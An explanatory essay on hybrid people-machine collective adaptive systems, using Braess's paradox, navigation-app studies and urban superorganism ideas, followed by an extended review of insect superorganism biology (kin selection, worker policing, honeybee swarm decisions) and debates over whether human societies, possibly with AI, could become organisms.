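# People and Machines as One Adaptive System: Superorganisms, Incentives and Steering

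## What a collective adaptive system is

A collective adaptive system is a large group of agents whose joint behaviour adjusts to changing conditions without anyone directing every part. An agent is anything that senses, chooses and acts, such as a person, program or robot. Most agents know little beyond their own surroundings. Examples include an ant colony and a power grid with thousands of small producers. A hybrid collective is a collective adaptive system whose agents include both people and machines, such as a company that runs partly on AI agents, or a city's drivers together with their navigation apps.

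Each driver asks an app for the quickest way to work, and the app answers that one request. Even if every driver gets a correct answer, traffic as a whole can be slower than it needs to be. In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that opening a new road can make every trip take longer, even when every driver picks the quickest route.

### Braess's paradox

*Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) illustrates the paradox with 4,000 drivers who travel from Start to End every morning. One route passes through a junction A, the other through a junction B. The road from Start to A is narrow, and its travel time in minutes is the number of cars on it divided by 100. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in reverse order, with the wide road from Start to B and the narrow one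 from B to End.

If *n* drivers go through A, their trip takes *n*/100 + 45 minutes, and the trip through B takes (4,000 − *n*)/100 + 45. The two times are equal when *n* is 2,000, and everyone then spends 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. If a few more drivers choose A one morning, that route slows down and some of them switch back to B. The even split is an equilibrium, a state in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice.

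Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to try Start–A–B–End spends 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes and saves 25. Others follow, because the narrow road from Start to A takes 40 minutes even with all 4,000 cars on it, which is still less than the 45 minutes from Start to B. The same is true of the two roads into End. So everyone takes the link and spends 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returned to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody returns.

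The steps in between are worth working out. Suppose that some drivers use the link and the rest divide evenly between the old routes:

| Drivers using the link | Minutes by the link | Minutes by an old route | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 (for the first to try it) | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 (for anyone who left it) | 80 |

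With 500 users, the link slightly shortens the average trip. With 1,000 the gain is gone, and beyond that the average trip keeps getting longer. Yet the link is quicker than the old routes in every row, so drivers keep joining. The first driver to switch saves 25 minutes and adds a hundredth of a minute to each of about 2,000 other trips, or 20 minutes in all, so the group saves time overall. Once 1,000 have switched, the next driver saves 20 minutes but adds 25 to other people's trips. That driver doesn't notice the added time because it is spread among strangers, who each lose less than a second. Private and collective interests can therefore conflict even when nobody is stupid or malicious.

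The example also illustrates most of the vocabulary. Feedback occurs when the outcome of earlier choices affects later ones, as when today's travel times shape tomorrow's routes. Adaptation is a change in the system's overall pattern when conditions change, as when traffic shifted after the link opened. Emergence occurs when the system as a whole shows a pattern that no single agent chose or contains, such as the 80-minute morning. That pattern is also adaptive, but adaptation does not always benefit the agents. The drivers adjusted completely to the new road, and the adjustment made all of them worse off.

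With these road times, the link's effect depends on the number of drivers. It speeds everyone up below 3,000, slows everyone down between 3,000 and 9,000, and goes unused above 9,000. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) reports the same pattern for the classic version of the problem, where adding a road raises each driver's travel time from 83 to 92 when demand is six vehicles per unit of time. In that version, the paradox occurs only when demand is between 2.58 and 8.89. The paper also notes that the paradox requires drivers to choose their own routes. A controller who routed every car to minimise total travel time could leave a harmful road unused.

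Evidence from real streets is weaker than the paradox's fame suggests. Nagurney and Nagurney collect cases in which traffic improved after a closure: a new street in Stuttgart, 42nd Street in New York on Earth Day 1990, and a main tunnel in Seoul in 1999. Many of these reports come from the popular press, and nobody could hold the number of drivers fixed during the closures, so traffic may have improved because some people stayed at home.

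Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took trips from GPS data, requested routes from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom, and raised the share of cars following those routes from none to all in steps of ten percentage points. In heavy traffic at full adoption, cars used 12–14% fewer road segments in Florence than with no adoption, 10–14% fewer in Rome and 4–7% fewer in Milan. Carbon dioxide emissions fell at low adoption, but the effect of higher adoption depended on the city and the service. In Rome, emissions with Bing Maps were lowest at 20% adoption and rose at higher adoption to 9% above the level without any app. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions by 19–22% when every car followed their routes. A TomTom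 service that weighs fuel use against travel time showed much the same trends as the rest.

These simulations only partly resemble the table above, because no new road opens in them. They also leave out a feedback loop that matters in practice, in which a working app reacts to a jam as it forms. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the recommendations they received reflected typical traffic.

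*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) cites work in which socially optimal routes cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30%, though this saved each traveller one to three minutes. Google has since tested a version of this, using Google Maps to reroute a small portion of drivers in ten US cities, according to Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026). Google Research reports that travel times improved across the network, including for people who did not use the app. This is the company's account of its own product, but it is consistent with the calculation that moving a few cars to other roads can help everyone.

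### The engineers' definition

The term comes from engineers. In the early 2010s, European research on such systems centred on a programme called Fundamentals of Collective Adaptive Systems (FoCAS), which held its second workshop in 2014. In December of that year, computer scientists met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a research centre in Germany, to work out how to model and check these systems. They started from the practical problem that people cannot watch every interaction in a large network and correct it by hand. The network therefore has to adjust by itself and still meet its requirements.

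The seminar's report, *Collective Adaptive Systems* (Hillston, Pitt and colleagues, 2015), defines "collective" and "adaptive" separately. A system is collective if its work requires the coordinated effort of individual entities acting as a group. It is adaptive if its structure, functions, components or rules may change while it runs, either in response to events or in anticipation of them. One example in the report is the power grid, where operators schedule the big plants in 15-minute steps while small solar, wind and biogas producers feed in electricity without outside control. The grid still stays roughly stable, an emergent result that no single plant or operator could produce alone. Emergent behavior can also be unwelcome. In cloud computing, automatic adjustments by many programs can set off oscillations that nobody designed.

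Braess's drivers coordinate nothing on purpose, so on a strict reading of "collective" they perhaps don't qualify. But another working group at the same seminar required only a large number of individuals who show group behaviour, and it counted systems whose agents compete, such as phones that contend for bandwidth. This wider definition is more useful, because one that required cooperation would exclude the cases in which something goes wrong.

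The term "collective adaptive system" overlaps with several others, including "complex adaptive system", which shares the abbreviation CAS. "Complex adaptive system" is the older and broader scientific term for anything with many interacting parts that adapt and an overall behaviour that is hard to predict from those parts, such as an ecosystem, an immune system or an economy. Engineers who speak of a collective adaptive system usually have to build or run one, so they have requirements for it to meet.

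A multi-agent system is any system whose components are agents, so three warehouse robots under one central planner qualify. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes coordination among clever agents from collective intelligence, which also needs mechanisms that reconcile each agent's objectives with those of the community. The drivers in Braess's paradox have no such mechanisms.

A crowd is many people in one place, or many people who respond to the same request. If ten thousand visitors to a fair each guess the weight of an ox without hearing any other guess, their average may be very accurate, but the group is not adjusting to anything. The same people leaving a stadium do form a collective adaptive system, because each person reacts to those ahead. A socio-technical system is any arrangement that depends on both people and technology to work, whether or not it adapts, so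 a payroll office with fixed procedures is one. Hillston and colleagues use the term "socio-technical collective adaptive systems" for systems that fit both definitions, which are the hybrid collectives defined above.

Software teams are a current example of the overlap. *Rethinking Software Development as a Self-Adaptive Socio-Technical System* (2026) describes teams of people and AI agents in which how the work is organised changes along with the code: who takes part, who holds authority, what information each participant gets, and how results are verified. The paper offers a lightweight proof of concept and a research agenda, so it is more a proposal than a finding.

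### What people change

An engineer who dislikes how a robot behaves can rewrite its program, but can't do the same to a commuter. Hillston and colleagues centre their discussion of hybrid systems on this limit, and say that engineers can only shape the surroundings in which people act.

People may refuse to follow a system's instructions. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that navigation services optimise each request separately, since a service can neither enforce nor predict drivers' compliance. A plan that is best for the city is of limited use if the drivers it sends on longer routes ignore it.

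In the Dagstuhl group's account, people also respond to the incentives a policy implies, or interpret the policy so that they already comply with it. For example, a driver may decide that "residents only" covers visiting a friend. The group also describes people using technology in ways its makers never expected, and making errors that range from honest accidents to malice. People also have limited attention, so a system that keeps asking its members for decisions will wear them out.

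People can write the rules as well as bend them. One system the group discusses is meant to reduce rudeness in shared offices. The occupants propose norms and vote on them, and they keep doing so because both the occupants and their habits change. The agents in this system therefore revise the standard for judging whether it works.

Jennings, Moreau and colleagues (2014) use the term "human-agent collectives" for systems in which people and software agents work together and the lead passes between them. They imagine the days after a natural disaster. A person or a program proposes a plan, rescuers change it, and software replans around their changes. Drones then survey an area on their own, with instructions not to disturb anyone until they finish, but hand control back when they must manoeuvre in a tight space. As the effort grows to hundreds of responders, the coordinators may leave more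 of the allocation to software, and step in again when its estimates of how tired people are turn out wrong. At the time, Jennings and colleagues saw only early examples, including Waze, the navigation app that combines drivers' reports with sensor data.

The term is still in use. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) gives it a formal definition with five parts: a set of people, a set of artificial agents, a shared environment, a map of who can influence whom, and a causal model of how actions produce outcomes. The paper then scores the autonomy of the whole as

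Λ = (1/*k*) Σ *A*(*mᵢ*) · *η*(*mᵢ*)

where *k* is the number of machines, *A* is the autonomy of each machine, and *η* is the number of people and machines it influences directly, divided by the same count for the best-connected machine. A highly autonomous machine that influences nobody adds nothing to the score. The same machine at the hub of the network adds a great deal, which seems the right way round.

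### Traces, ants and cities

Agents can coordinate without communicating directly, through traces they leave in a shared environment. Biologists call this stigmergy. For example, an ant that finds food leaves pheromone, a scented chemical, on the ground. Other ants that come across the scent follow it towards the stronger end, reach the food and lay down more. Ants on a short path complete the trip sooner, so scent builds up faster there, and the colony ends up on a short path without any ant comparing routes. When a food source runs out, the path to it fades because pheromone evaporates.

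Navigation apps work partly this way. A phone in a moving car adds a speed reading to a shared map, and the reading changes the route the next driver gets. Unlike pheromone, which attracts more ants, a record of slow cars sends drivers elsewhere.

In *Toward Sociotechnical Urban Superorganisms*, Franco Zambonelli (2012) took the ant colony as a model and predicted that everybody would sooner or later belong to an urban superorganism, a city whose people and devices act together for the good of all. In *Engineering Self-organizing Urban Superorganisms*, Zambonelli (2015) described the mechanism as a loop. People and sensors gather information about the city, people and computers make sense of it, and both then act, which changes the city and starts the loop again. For instance, traffic lights and public displays might steer cars and pedestrians, or a service might match the planned trips of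 people and parcels so that they share vehicles. Zambonelli complained that most smart-city projects gathered and analysed data for officials but neglected the acting.

The 2015 scheme gave simple pattern analysis to machines and the recognition of complex situations to people, a division that current AI has largely made outdated. The term "superorganism" is also too strong for shared rides, because in biology it means a colony so integrated that it functions and reproduces as a unit. Zambonelli's definition is looser, but it still requires the members to serve the good of the ensemble. Braess's drivers have the whole loop of sensing, understanding and acting, but their choices don't benefit the group or themselves.

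### Incentives and reward functions

One of the open questions Zambonelli listed is how to make people willing to act as part of such a whole. The usual tool is an incentive, which is a payment, penalty, status or piece of information meant to change what a person chooses. Jennings and colleagues include money and tax benefits, public credit such as a place on a leaderboard, and people's existing interest in a cause or hobby.

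For a machine that learns, the corresponding tool is a reward function, a rule that scores what the machine does. Training then changes the machine to raise its score. People often call both tools "rewards", but an incentive acts on a person who already has purposes. A driver who meets a toll on Braess's link weighs it against being late for work or having to collect a child from school, and may pay it. A reward function instead helps to form the machine's behaviour in the first place. If a designer rewards a routing program only for its own passenger's speed, its training takes no account of the delay to other cars, and 4,000 well-trained copies would settle into the 80-minute drive.

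## When an insect colony counts as an organism

The name of Zambonelli's urban superorganism comes from the study of social insects. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler made the classic case for calling an insect colony an organism in a 1910 lecture, published in 1911 as *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*. Wheeler defined an organism as a coordinated system that feeds itself, produces other systems like itself, and protects itself and usually its offspring, a definition that does not require the system's parts to touch.

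Wheeler argued that an ant colony literally meets the definition. It acts as a unit, defends itself fiercely and generally refuses to merge with other colonies. Its size is typical of its species. Colonies of some species never exceed fifty or a hundred ants, even when food is plentiful, while others reach tens of thousands. Its members also fall into two groups, as the cells of a body do. The queen and the young winged males and females correspond to the germ line, the cells that can pass genes to the next generation. The sterile workers and soldiers correspond to the soma, the rest of the body.

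A colony also matures. A mated queen shuts herself in a cavity and feeds her first brood from her own fat and the wing muscles she no longer needs. The first workers are few and unusually small, but they fetch food. Later broods are larger, and eventually the colony produces new queens and males. It may then last thirty or forty years, although no worker lives longer than about four.

Wheeler's last argument was that colonies repair themselves. A young queen who loses all her workers will rear new ones if she has enough fat left. If the queen is missing, a worker often starts to lay, though its unfertilised eggs cannot become workers or queens. Repair can also go wrong, as when the larvae of one beetle eat so much of the brood of the ant *Formica sanguinea* that the ants try to turn their remaining queen larvae into workers. They start too late and get useless creatures halfway between the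 two.

Wheeler knew that the queen gives no orders, and left open what does coordinate a colony.

### Decline and return

The idea lost ground around the 1960s. Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno (2019), in *Revising the Superorganism*, attribute this to Alfred Emerson, a termite specialist who took over Wheeler's concept but used it mainly as an analogy to guide research, and to biologists' growing preference for explanations based on genes and kinship. Emerson and other Chicago ecologists had also applied organism-like thinking to whole communities of species. Huneman (2025), in *The Chicago school of ecology's evolutionary superorganism and the clements-wright connection*, describes how that larger theory collapsed in the 1950s, when ecologists turned to explaining populations by their density.

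The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson revived the idea of the superorganism in 1989, on new grounds. They argued that a group is an organism if natural selection acts on it as a unit, with selection between groups outweighing selection within them. In 2009 the ant specialists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson published a book titled *The Superorganism*. But Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, complain that biologists after the 1970s largely neglected Wheeler's point about castes and ended up with several conflicting concepts of the superorganism.

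### Rival tests

The oldest test is functional integration, meaning that the parts do different jobs and regulate one another so that the whole keeps working. Canciani and colleagues give the example of *Pheidole* ants, whose soldiers give off a pheromone that stops larvae from becoming soldiers. The number of new soldiers therefore falls when there are too many and rises when there are too few, which corrects the ratio over a few generations of workers. Most researchers explain such regulation by local interactions alone. Canciani and colleagues think honeybee colonies also have a higher level of control that modulates those interactions, but both sides agree that the colonies are functionally integrated.

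Queller and Strassmann (2009), in *Beyond Society*, proposed a different test, in which an organism is a living thing whose parts cooperate a great deal and conflict very little. They measure cooperation and conflict separately because the opposite of cooperation is its absence, not conflict. A group with a lot of both is a society. Many familiar features of organisms are optional under this test, including physical contact, close kinship and even membership of one species. According to *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), Rice University's account of the work, a honeybee colony passes the test, but a city fails because it has too much conflict.

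The Danish-based biologist Jacobus Boomsma sets a narrower test, which goes back to Wheeler's castes. Two conditions have to hold:

- The workers are committed to their role irreversibly. They develop before adulthood into a form that cannot mate, though in ants, bees and wasps they may still be able to lay unfertilised eggs, which become males.
- The group is genetically closed. Once the founders have mated, no new genes enter.

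The naked mole-rat, a burrowing African rodent, does very well on the first test, functional integration. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, points out that its breeders and helpers cannot produce young without each other, and that colony members share a tunnel system, recruit one another to food and defend the nest together. But a helper can mate with an outsider and become a breeder, so the colony is open, its helpers are not committed for life, and it fails Boomsma's test. The same goes for the epiponine wasps of the American tropics.

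Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, worked out when biologists may treat an insect colony as a single agent that maximises its own reproductive success. They modelled colonies with one queen and sterile workers, and checked six links between natural selection and this view of the colony. One link is that if every colony already does as well as possible, no rare new genetic variant can spread. All six held whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both shaped the colony, although selection can improve what the workers contribute only if they are related to the queen. All six fail once workers lay eggs or several queens share a nest, because selection then also acts inside the colony. Complete reproductive monopoly by one queen is rare, and biologists have described it only in some ants and stingless bees. Even honeybees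 don't meet this strict standard, because their workers can lay male eggs.

So whether a colony counts as an organism depends on what the label is for. Someone who studies how a colony keeps its nest warm needs to know little more than whether the colony is functionally integrated. Boomsma's test suits a historian of evolution because it identifies a step that lineages seldom or never reverse. *Contextual organismality* cites an older warning by the biologists Francis Ratnieks and Kern Reeve against using "superorganism" as an all-or-nothing category, and the mole-rat case supports that warning.

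### Why a worker gives up its own offspring

None of these tests explains how sterile workers could evolve at all, since a worker without offspring seems to leave no genes behind. The British biologist William Hamilton solved the problem in 1964. A gene that makes its carrier help relatives can spread, because those relatives are likely to carry copies of it. For a daughter who could either stay and help her mother or leave and breed, evolution favours helping when

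*b* × *r*(sibling) > *c* × *r*(offspring)

Here *b* is the number of extra siblings she rears by helping, *c* is the number of offspring she gives up, and *r* is relatedness, roughly the share of genes two animals have in common through recent descent.

A parent passes half its genes to each offspring, so *r*(offspring) is 0.5. In termites, as in people, full siblings are also related by 0.5 on average. In ants, bees and wasps, males grow from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of genes, which they pass on whole. Full sisters therefore share all the genes they get from their father and, on average, half of those they get from their mother, which gives 0.75. A female is related to her brother by only 0.25, since he has no father. If she rears equal numbers of sisters and brothers, her average relatedness to them is again 0.5.

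Suppose a young wasp could either raise four offspring alone or help her mother raise five extra siblings. She is related to both offspring and siblings by an average of 0.5, so helping scores 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 and leaving scores 4 × 0.5 = 2. Because the 0.5 appears on both sides, the rule reduces to *b* > *c*, and she should help if doing so adds even slightly more siblings than the offspring she gives up. If her mother had mated with two males who fathered equal shares, the average sister would be related to her by 0.5 and the average sibling by 0.375. Five siblings would then score 1.875, less than the 2 for her own offspring, and she should leave.

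This is why Boomsma emphasizes lifetime monogamy. A termite queen stays with one male. An ant, bee or wasp queen mates only at the start of her adult life, and if she mates with just one male, every later brood consists of full siblings. For as long as she lives, raising a sibling then passes on as many of a helper's genes, on average, as raising an offspring would, so natural selection can favor a body that can only help.

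The historical record fits this, as Twyman and Gardner report wide agreement that permanent worker castes arose only in lineages whose queens mated once. Honeybee queens now mate with many males, but they began doing so after workers could no longer found their own colonies. It is less clear how strict the requirement for single mating was. In the model from *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (2025), helping can evolve even if queens mate two or three times, provided that helpers are productive enough. At the productivity observed in the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, helping evolves in the model only if queens mate once.

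Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson rejected this whole approach in 2010, arguing that close kinship is more likely a result of colony life than its cause. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* (Sgolastra, 2025) summarises their view that ecological advantages such as winning nest sites come first and selection between groups completes the process. Hamilton's rule allows for ecology, which sets *b* and *c*. But if close kinship only came afterwards, it is hard to see why permanent castes never began with queens who had several mates.

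### Policing

An average of 0.5 hides some disagreement about sons. A worker's relatedness to the males that the colony might raise depends on how many mates the queen had:

| Queen's mates (equal shares) | Worker's own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A worker always does best by having sons of its own. But if the queen has mated with more than two males, a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, so it gains by destroying other workers' eggs. This behavior, called worker policing, doesn't require any worker to care about the colony. Workers can gain from policing even when the queen has mated only once, if those that lay eggs neglect their other work.

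In 1989, Ratnieks and Visscher showed that honeybee workers police each other's reproduction, removing eggs laid by other workers much faster than eggs laid by the queen. Later studies estimate that workers lay about 7% of the male eggs in a colony with a queen, but that only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. Honeybees therefore depart slightly from Twyman and Gardner's assumption that workers are sterile, but policing keeps selection within the colony weak enough that treating the colony as a single agent remains a fair approximation.

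### Did suppressing conflict make the colony?

The evolution of solitary insects into a colony with permanent castes is a transition in individuality, in which formerly independent units become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole. David Queller divided such transitions into two kinds. Fraternal transitions join relatives, such as the cells of a body or the insects of a colony, and one relative can give up breeding because another passes on the same genes. Egalitarian transitions join unrelated partners. The standard example is the complex cell, which began when one microbe took in another whose descendants became the mitochondria that power the cell. Neither partner could gain by giving up reproduction for the other, so both lines had to keep reproducing.

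Boomsma and Andrew Bourke, a British biologist, disagree about how much the control of conflict contributed to the fraternal kind. In Boomsma's account, there was no conflict to control at the start, because under lifetime monogamy every potential worker values siblings and offspring equally, just as all cells in a clone have a relatedness of 1 to each other. Policing evolved later, in colonies that were already superorganisms. The remaining conflicts are over how a colony divides its resources, such as between males and females, and do not hamper how it gathers them.

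Bourke accepts the equality but says it settles only one of the three decisions a potential worker faces, whether to help or leave. The second decision, whether to develop as a worker or a queen, can cause conflict. A female larva that becomes a worker gives up offspring (relatedness 0.5) so that a sister can have them instead (0.375 in ants, bees and wasps), and should resist unless the adults control how it is fed. The third decision is whether to keep the ability to mate and take over from the queen. A worker who took over would have offspring in place of siblings, and she is related to both by 0.5. But the queen would get grandchildren (0.25) in place of offspring, and the other workers would get nieces and nephews in place of siblings. In the small colonies of early social life, where queens die sooner and few rivals compete to replace them, keeping that ability could well benefit a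 worker.

Bourke's evidence includes bumblebee and wasp workers that still have the organ for storing sperm, although they belong to species with distinct castes. He also cites workers that kill their queen, and others that leave to lay male eggs in other colonies' nests. Both behaviours reduce the colony's labour, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that conflict doesn't affect the gathering of resources. Bourke suggests that controlling such conflicts lets colonies grow, and that growth makes conflict easier to control, since one worker among thousands has little chance of becoming queen. This feedback could have kept *b* above *c* for the many generations that a permanent caste needs to evolve.

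Part of this dispute is about when to call the transition complete. Boomsma dates it to the first irreversible workers and Bourke to the point where integration is greatest, so policing comes after the transition in Boomsma's account and during it in Bourke's. The rest is a factual disagreement about whether the ancestors of caste-forming colonies had workers that could mate with outsiders. Boomsma says they never did, and the family trees of living species give him some support. Bourke doubts this because many solitary bees and wasps mate near the nest today. Neither denies that today's colonies contain conflicts, or that policing reduces them.

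### How a swarm chooses a home

A colony whose members want nearly the same thing still has to find out what to do. Honeybees face this problem in spring, when the old queen leaves a crowded nest with roughly 10,000 workers and the swarm hangs from a branch, homeless. The biologist Thomas Seeley spent decades studying what happens next, building on Martin Lindauer's observations in Germany in the 1950s. The queen has no part in the choice, which proceeds roughly as follows:

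1. **Scouting.** A few hundred experienced bees search several kilometres of country in all directions for hollow trees and other cavities. A scout that finds one inspects it inside and out.
2. **Dancing.** Back at the swarm, the scout performs a waggle dance, a repeated figure whose angle and length indicate the direction and distance of the site. The better the site, the more circuits it dances. Bees that follow the dance fly out, inspect the site for themselves, and may dance for it in turn.
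3. **Decay.** After each return trip the scout dances less, by about 15 circuits on average, and finally stops, however good the site is.
4. **Stop signals.** Scouts butt their heads against bees that are dancing for other sites and give a short beep, which makes those dancers more likely to quit.
5. **Quorum.** When some 20 to 30 scouts are at one site at the same time, they return and make a piping sound that prompts the resting bees to warm up their flight muscles. The swarm then takes off, and the scouts guide it.

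Decay amplifies the difference between good and mediocre sites, as well as clearing out old information. Suppose a scout from an excellent site starts with 90 dance circuits, a scout from a mediocre one starts with 30, and each dances 15 fewer circuits on each successive trip. The first dances 90, 75, 60, 45, 30 and 15 circuits, or 315 in all. The second dances 30 and 15, or 45 in all. The first scout started with three times as many circuits but dances seven times as many in total, even though neither bee has compared the two sites. Recruits who dance themselves then multiply the difference further.

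Seeley and Susannah Buhrman filmed the dances on three swarms and reported in 1999 that scouts at first advertised a dozen or more sites but ended up advertising only one. The winner was not always the first site found. Most scouts for the losing sites stopped dancing, and few switched to the winner. To test how good the choices are, Seeley and Buhrman set out five nest boxes on an island off Maine that has few natural cavities. One box held 40 litres, a size bees like, and the other four held an acceptable 15. They reported in 2001 that four of five swarms chose the large box. The sample is small, but a swarm choosing at random would pick the large box one time in five.

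The quorum was harder to demonstrate, because swarms might instead wait for the dancers to agree. In 2004 Seeley and Visscher gave each of four swarms two trials, one with a single box at the site and one with five identical boxes side by side. The five boxes spread out the same scouts, so they took longer to gather in any one box. Piping and take-off came much later in that trial, as expected if scouts respond to how many of them are at a box.

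To study stop signals, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues offered swarms two identical boxes and marked the scouts that visited each in a different colour. They reported in 2012 that dancers received stop signals mostly from scouts of the other colour. In their mathematical model, this mutual inhibition prevents a deadlock between two equally good sites.

### What holds it together

The procedure works only because scouts report honestly. A scout that danced 90 circuits for a poor hole could mislead the swarm, but it would have to live there too, and its genes reach the next generation almost entirely through the queen who moves in with it. Seeley's bees therefore don't need rewards for accurate dances or other bees to check them. The colony does need to check male eggs, because a worker's interests there differ from the colony's.

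The fate of a honeybee colony that loses its queen and cannot raise another suggests which of the two bonds matters more. The workers have no more siblings to rear. Within weeks many of them begin to lay eggs, policing breaks down, and the colony raises a last crop of males before it dies out.

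## Whether people and machines could form an organism

People have children of their own, whatever happens to the city or company they belong to, so they don't depend on a queen for descendants as a honeybee colony does. Many writers have still called society an organism, and they have meant at least three things by it. The weakest claim is that society resembles an organism. A stronger one is that society is as tightly integrated as an organism, so its members cannot live apart from it. The strongest is that people together with AI could become a unit of natural selection, as a honeybee colony is. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others, since a society could resemble an animal in many ways and still never produce offspring.

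### Resemblance

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, in *The Social Organism* (1860, reprinted in *Illustrations of Universal Progress*), observed that societies, like living bodies, start small, grow, become more complicated, develop parts that depend on one another, and outlast those parts. He also listed differences. A society has no definite outward shape, for instance, but he thought this mattered little because many plants have none either. He took more seriously the fact that only special tissue in an animal can feel, whereas every member of a society can. He concluded that a society has no welfare apart from that of its members, and this would still hold if some society turned out to be an organism in every biological sense.

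The comparison later fell into disrepute, but many publications have revived it over the past two decades, according to Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*. Some newer versions include machines. Gregory Stock's *Metaman* (1993) described humanity and its technology as one planet-wide superorganism. *The Global Superorganism*, by the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2007), described global society as a network that produces its own components, with a metabolism, a nervous system, and the market as a means of control. Heylighen's earlier paper with the psychologist Donald Campbell (1995), which appears in Principia Cybernetica's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, was more cautious. It concluded that humanity was not yet a superorganism and faced serious obstacles to becoming one.

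Analogies between organisms and systems of people and machines are easy to find but hard to test. For example, trucks carry goods much as blood carries oxygen, but we learn nothing new about trucks from the comparison.

### Integration over 12,000 years

In earlier transitions in individuality, groups grew by orders of magnitude, and their members specialised and lost the ability to live alone. Yohay Carmel, an environmental scientist in Israel, traced the same three traits through human history in *Human societal development* (2023). Size is the number of people in the largest society of the time, from a tribe to an empire. Specialisation is roughly the number of distinct occupations. Inseparability means that a person or small group cannot leave their society, survive and raise children without contact with any other society.

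| Period | Largest society | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15,000 years ago | Tribes of some hundreds, made up of bands of 25–40 | 2–4 |
| 15,000–12,000 years ago | A network of villages in the Levant, a few thousand people | No sign of an increase |
| From 5,800 years ago | Uruk in Mesopotamia, about 40,000, or 90,000 with its hinterland | More than 10 |
| From 5,100 years ago | Egypt, 0.9 million and later 1.6 million | More than 60 |
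| From 2,500 years ago | The Persian Empire, 17–35 million | Several hundred, in the later Roman Empire |
| Since 1982 | China, over 1 billion | 5,412 on a US government list |

The largest society grew about ten-million-fold. World population has grown only about a thousandfold since farming began, so most of the rise comes from people gathering into larger societies, which is a real change in how they live. But Carmel records only new maxima and leaves out the declines between them, so the series can only go up. The counts of occupations are also hard to compare, because a modern agency lists jobs systematically while an ancient count depends on which documents survived.

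Inseparability has the weakest support of the three properties because Carmel did not measure it. No data exist on how often groups broke away in the distant past. A few families of early farmers could leave and start again, as Polynesians did when they settled Easter Island in the twelfth or thirteenth century. Carmel reasons that townspeople could not, since no small group of them had all the necessary skills. He therefore treats inseparability as nearly complete in every city-state, kingdom and nation since. This is plausible, but it infers inseparability from specialisation, so it does not add a third line of evidence.

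Human history also departs from the biological pattern. In cells and insects, the first division of labour is between those that reproduce and those that don't, and it appears in groups of hundreds. People have no such division even in a society of billions. Carmel answers that culture can reorganise a society by changing what people do, without changing who has children. That may well be right, but a society reorganised this way would lack the reproductive division that made the insects' transition so hard to reverse.

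The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, doubts that most human groups are distinct enough to count as wholes. McShea regards a group as an entity if its members interact more with each other than with outsiders. But one person may belong to a family, a university department, a tennis club and a school board, and none of these fits inside another as a cell fits inside an organ. Carmel concedes this objection, which counts heavily against "society" as a candidate and less against a group with a payroll and restricted entry. McShea calls his own judgement impressionistic and suggests settling the question with data on who interacts with whom.

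Another objection is that people are too flexible to be parts of an organism. McShea notes that a firefighter can become a pianist, while a liver cell never turns into a nerve cell. But changing jobs doesn't make people independent, since a pianist who used to fight fires still can't make antibiotics. McShea's better argument is that a person is still physically capable of surviving alone in the wild. Mitochondria lost most of their genes and some worker insects lost their ovaries because selection on the larger whole removed parts its members no longer needed, but humans have lost nothing comparable.

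The economists John Gowdy and Lisi Krall argue that the economy integrates people into a superorganism. Krall (2023), in *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, starts with grain, which people can store. Because harvests are uncertain, farmers plant as much as they can. In good years the surplus feeds people who do other work, the population grows, and the larger population needs more grain. Ants and termites that farm fungus have a similar loop. Krall argues that global capitalism continues this expansion, and that people have trouble changing course even when it warms the climate and kills off other species.

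Gowdy and Krall made an earlier version of this argument. Krasnow (2016) objected in *Ultrasociality without group selection* that much of the psychology behind human cooperation is older than farming and did not come from selection between groups. The objection is weaker against Krall's later essay, because Krall accepts there that people were already highly social and says that "economic superorganism" is not a biological term. Krall's loop could explain why an economy is so hard to leave or redirect, even without natural selection among economies.

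### What selection would need

Natural selection can act on wholes only if they differ, reproduce, and have offspring that resemble them. In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) replies to Carmel that people may depend on one another completely without their society becoming something that reproduces. Societies mostly compete by growing or lasting, as a clump of aspen does when it spreads over a hillside from a single root system. Selection can work on growth, but more slowly than on a population of reproducing wholes, because there are fewer separate variants to select from at once.

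Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, agrees about societies. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he argues that human societies do not produce daughter societies as beehives do. People and ideas move between human groups, which blurs whatever a daughter group might inherit. Only harsh rules imposed from outside could keep the groups apart, and Rainey thinks people would have strong reasons to defect once those rules were gone.

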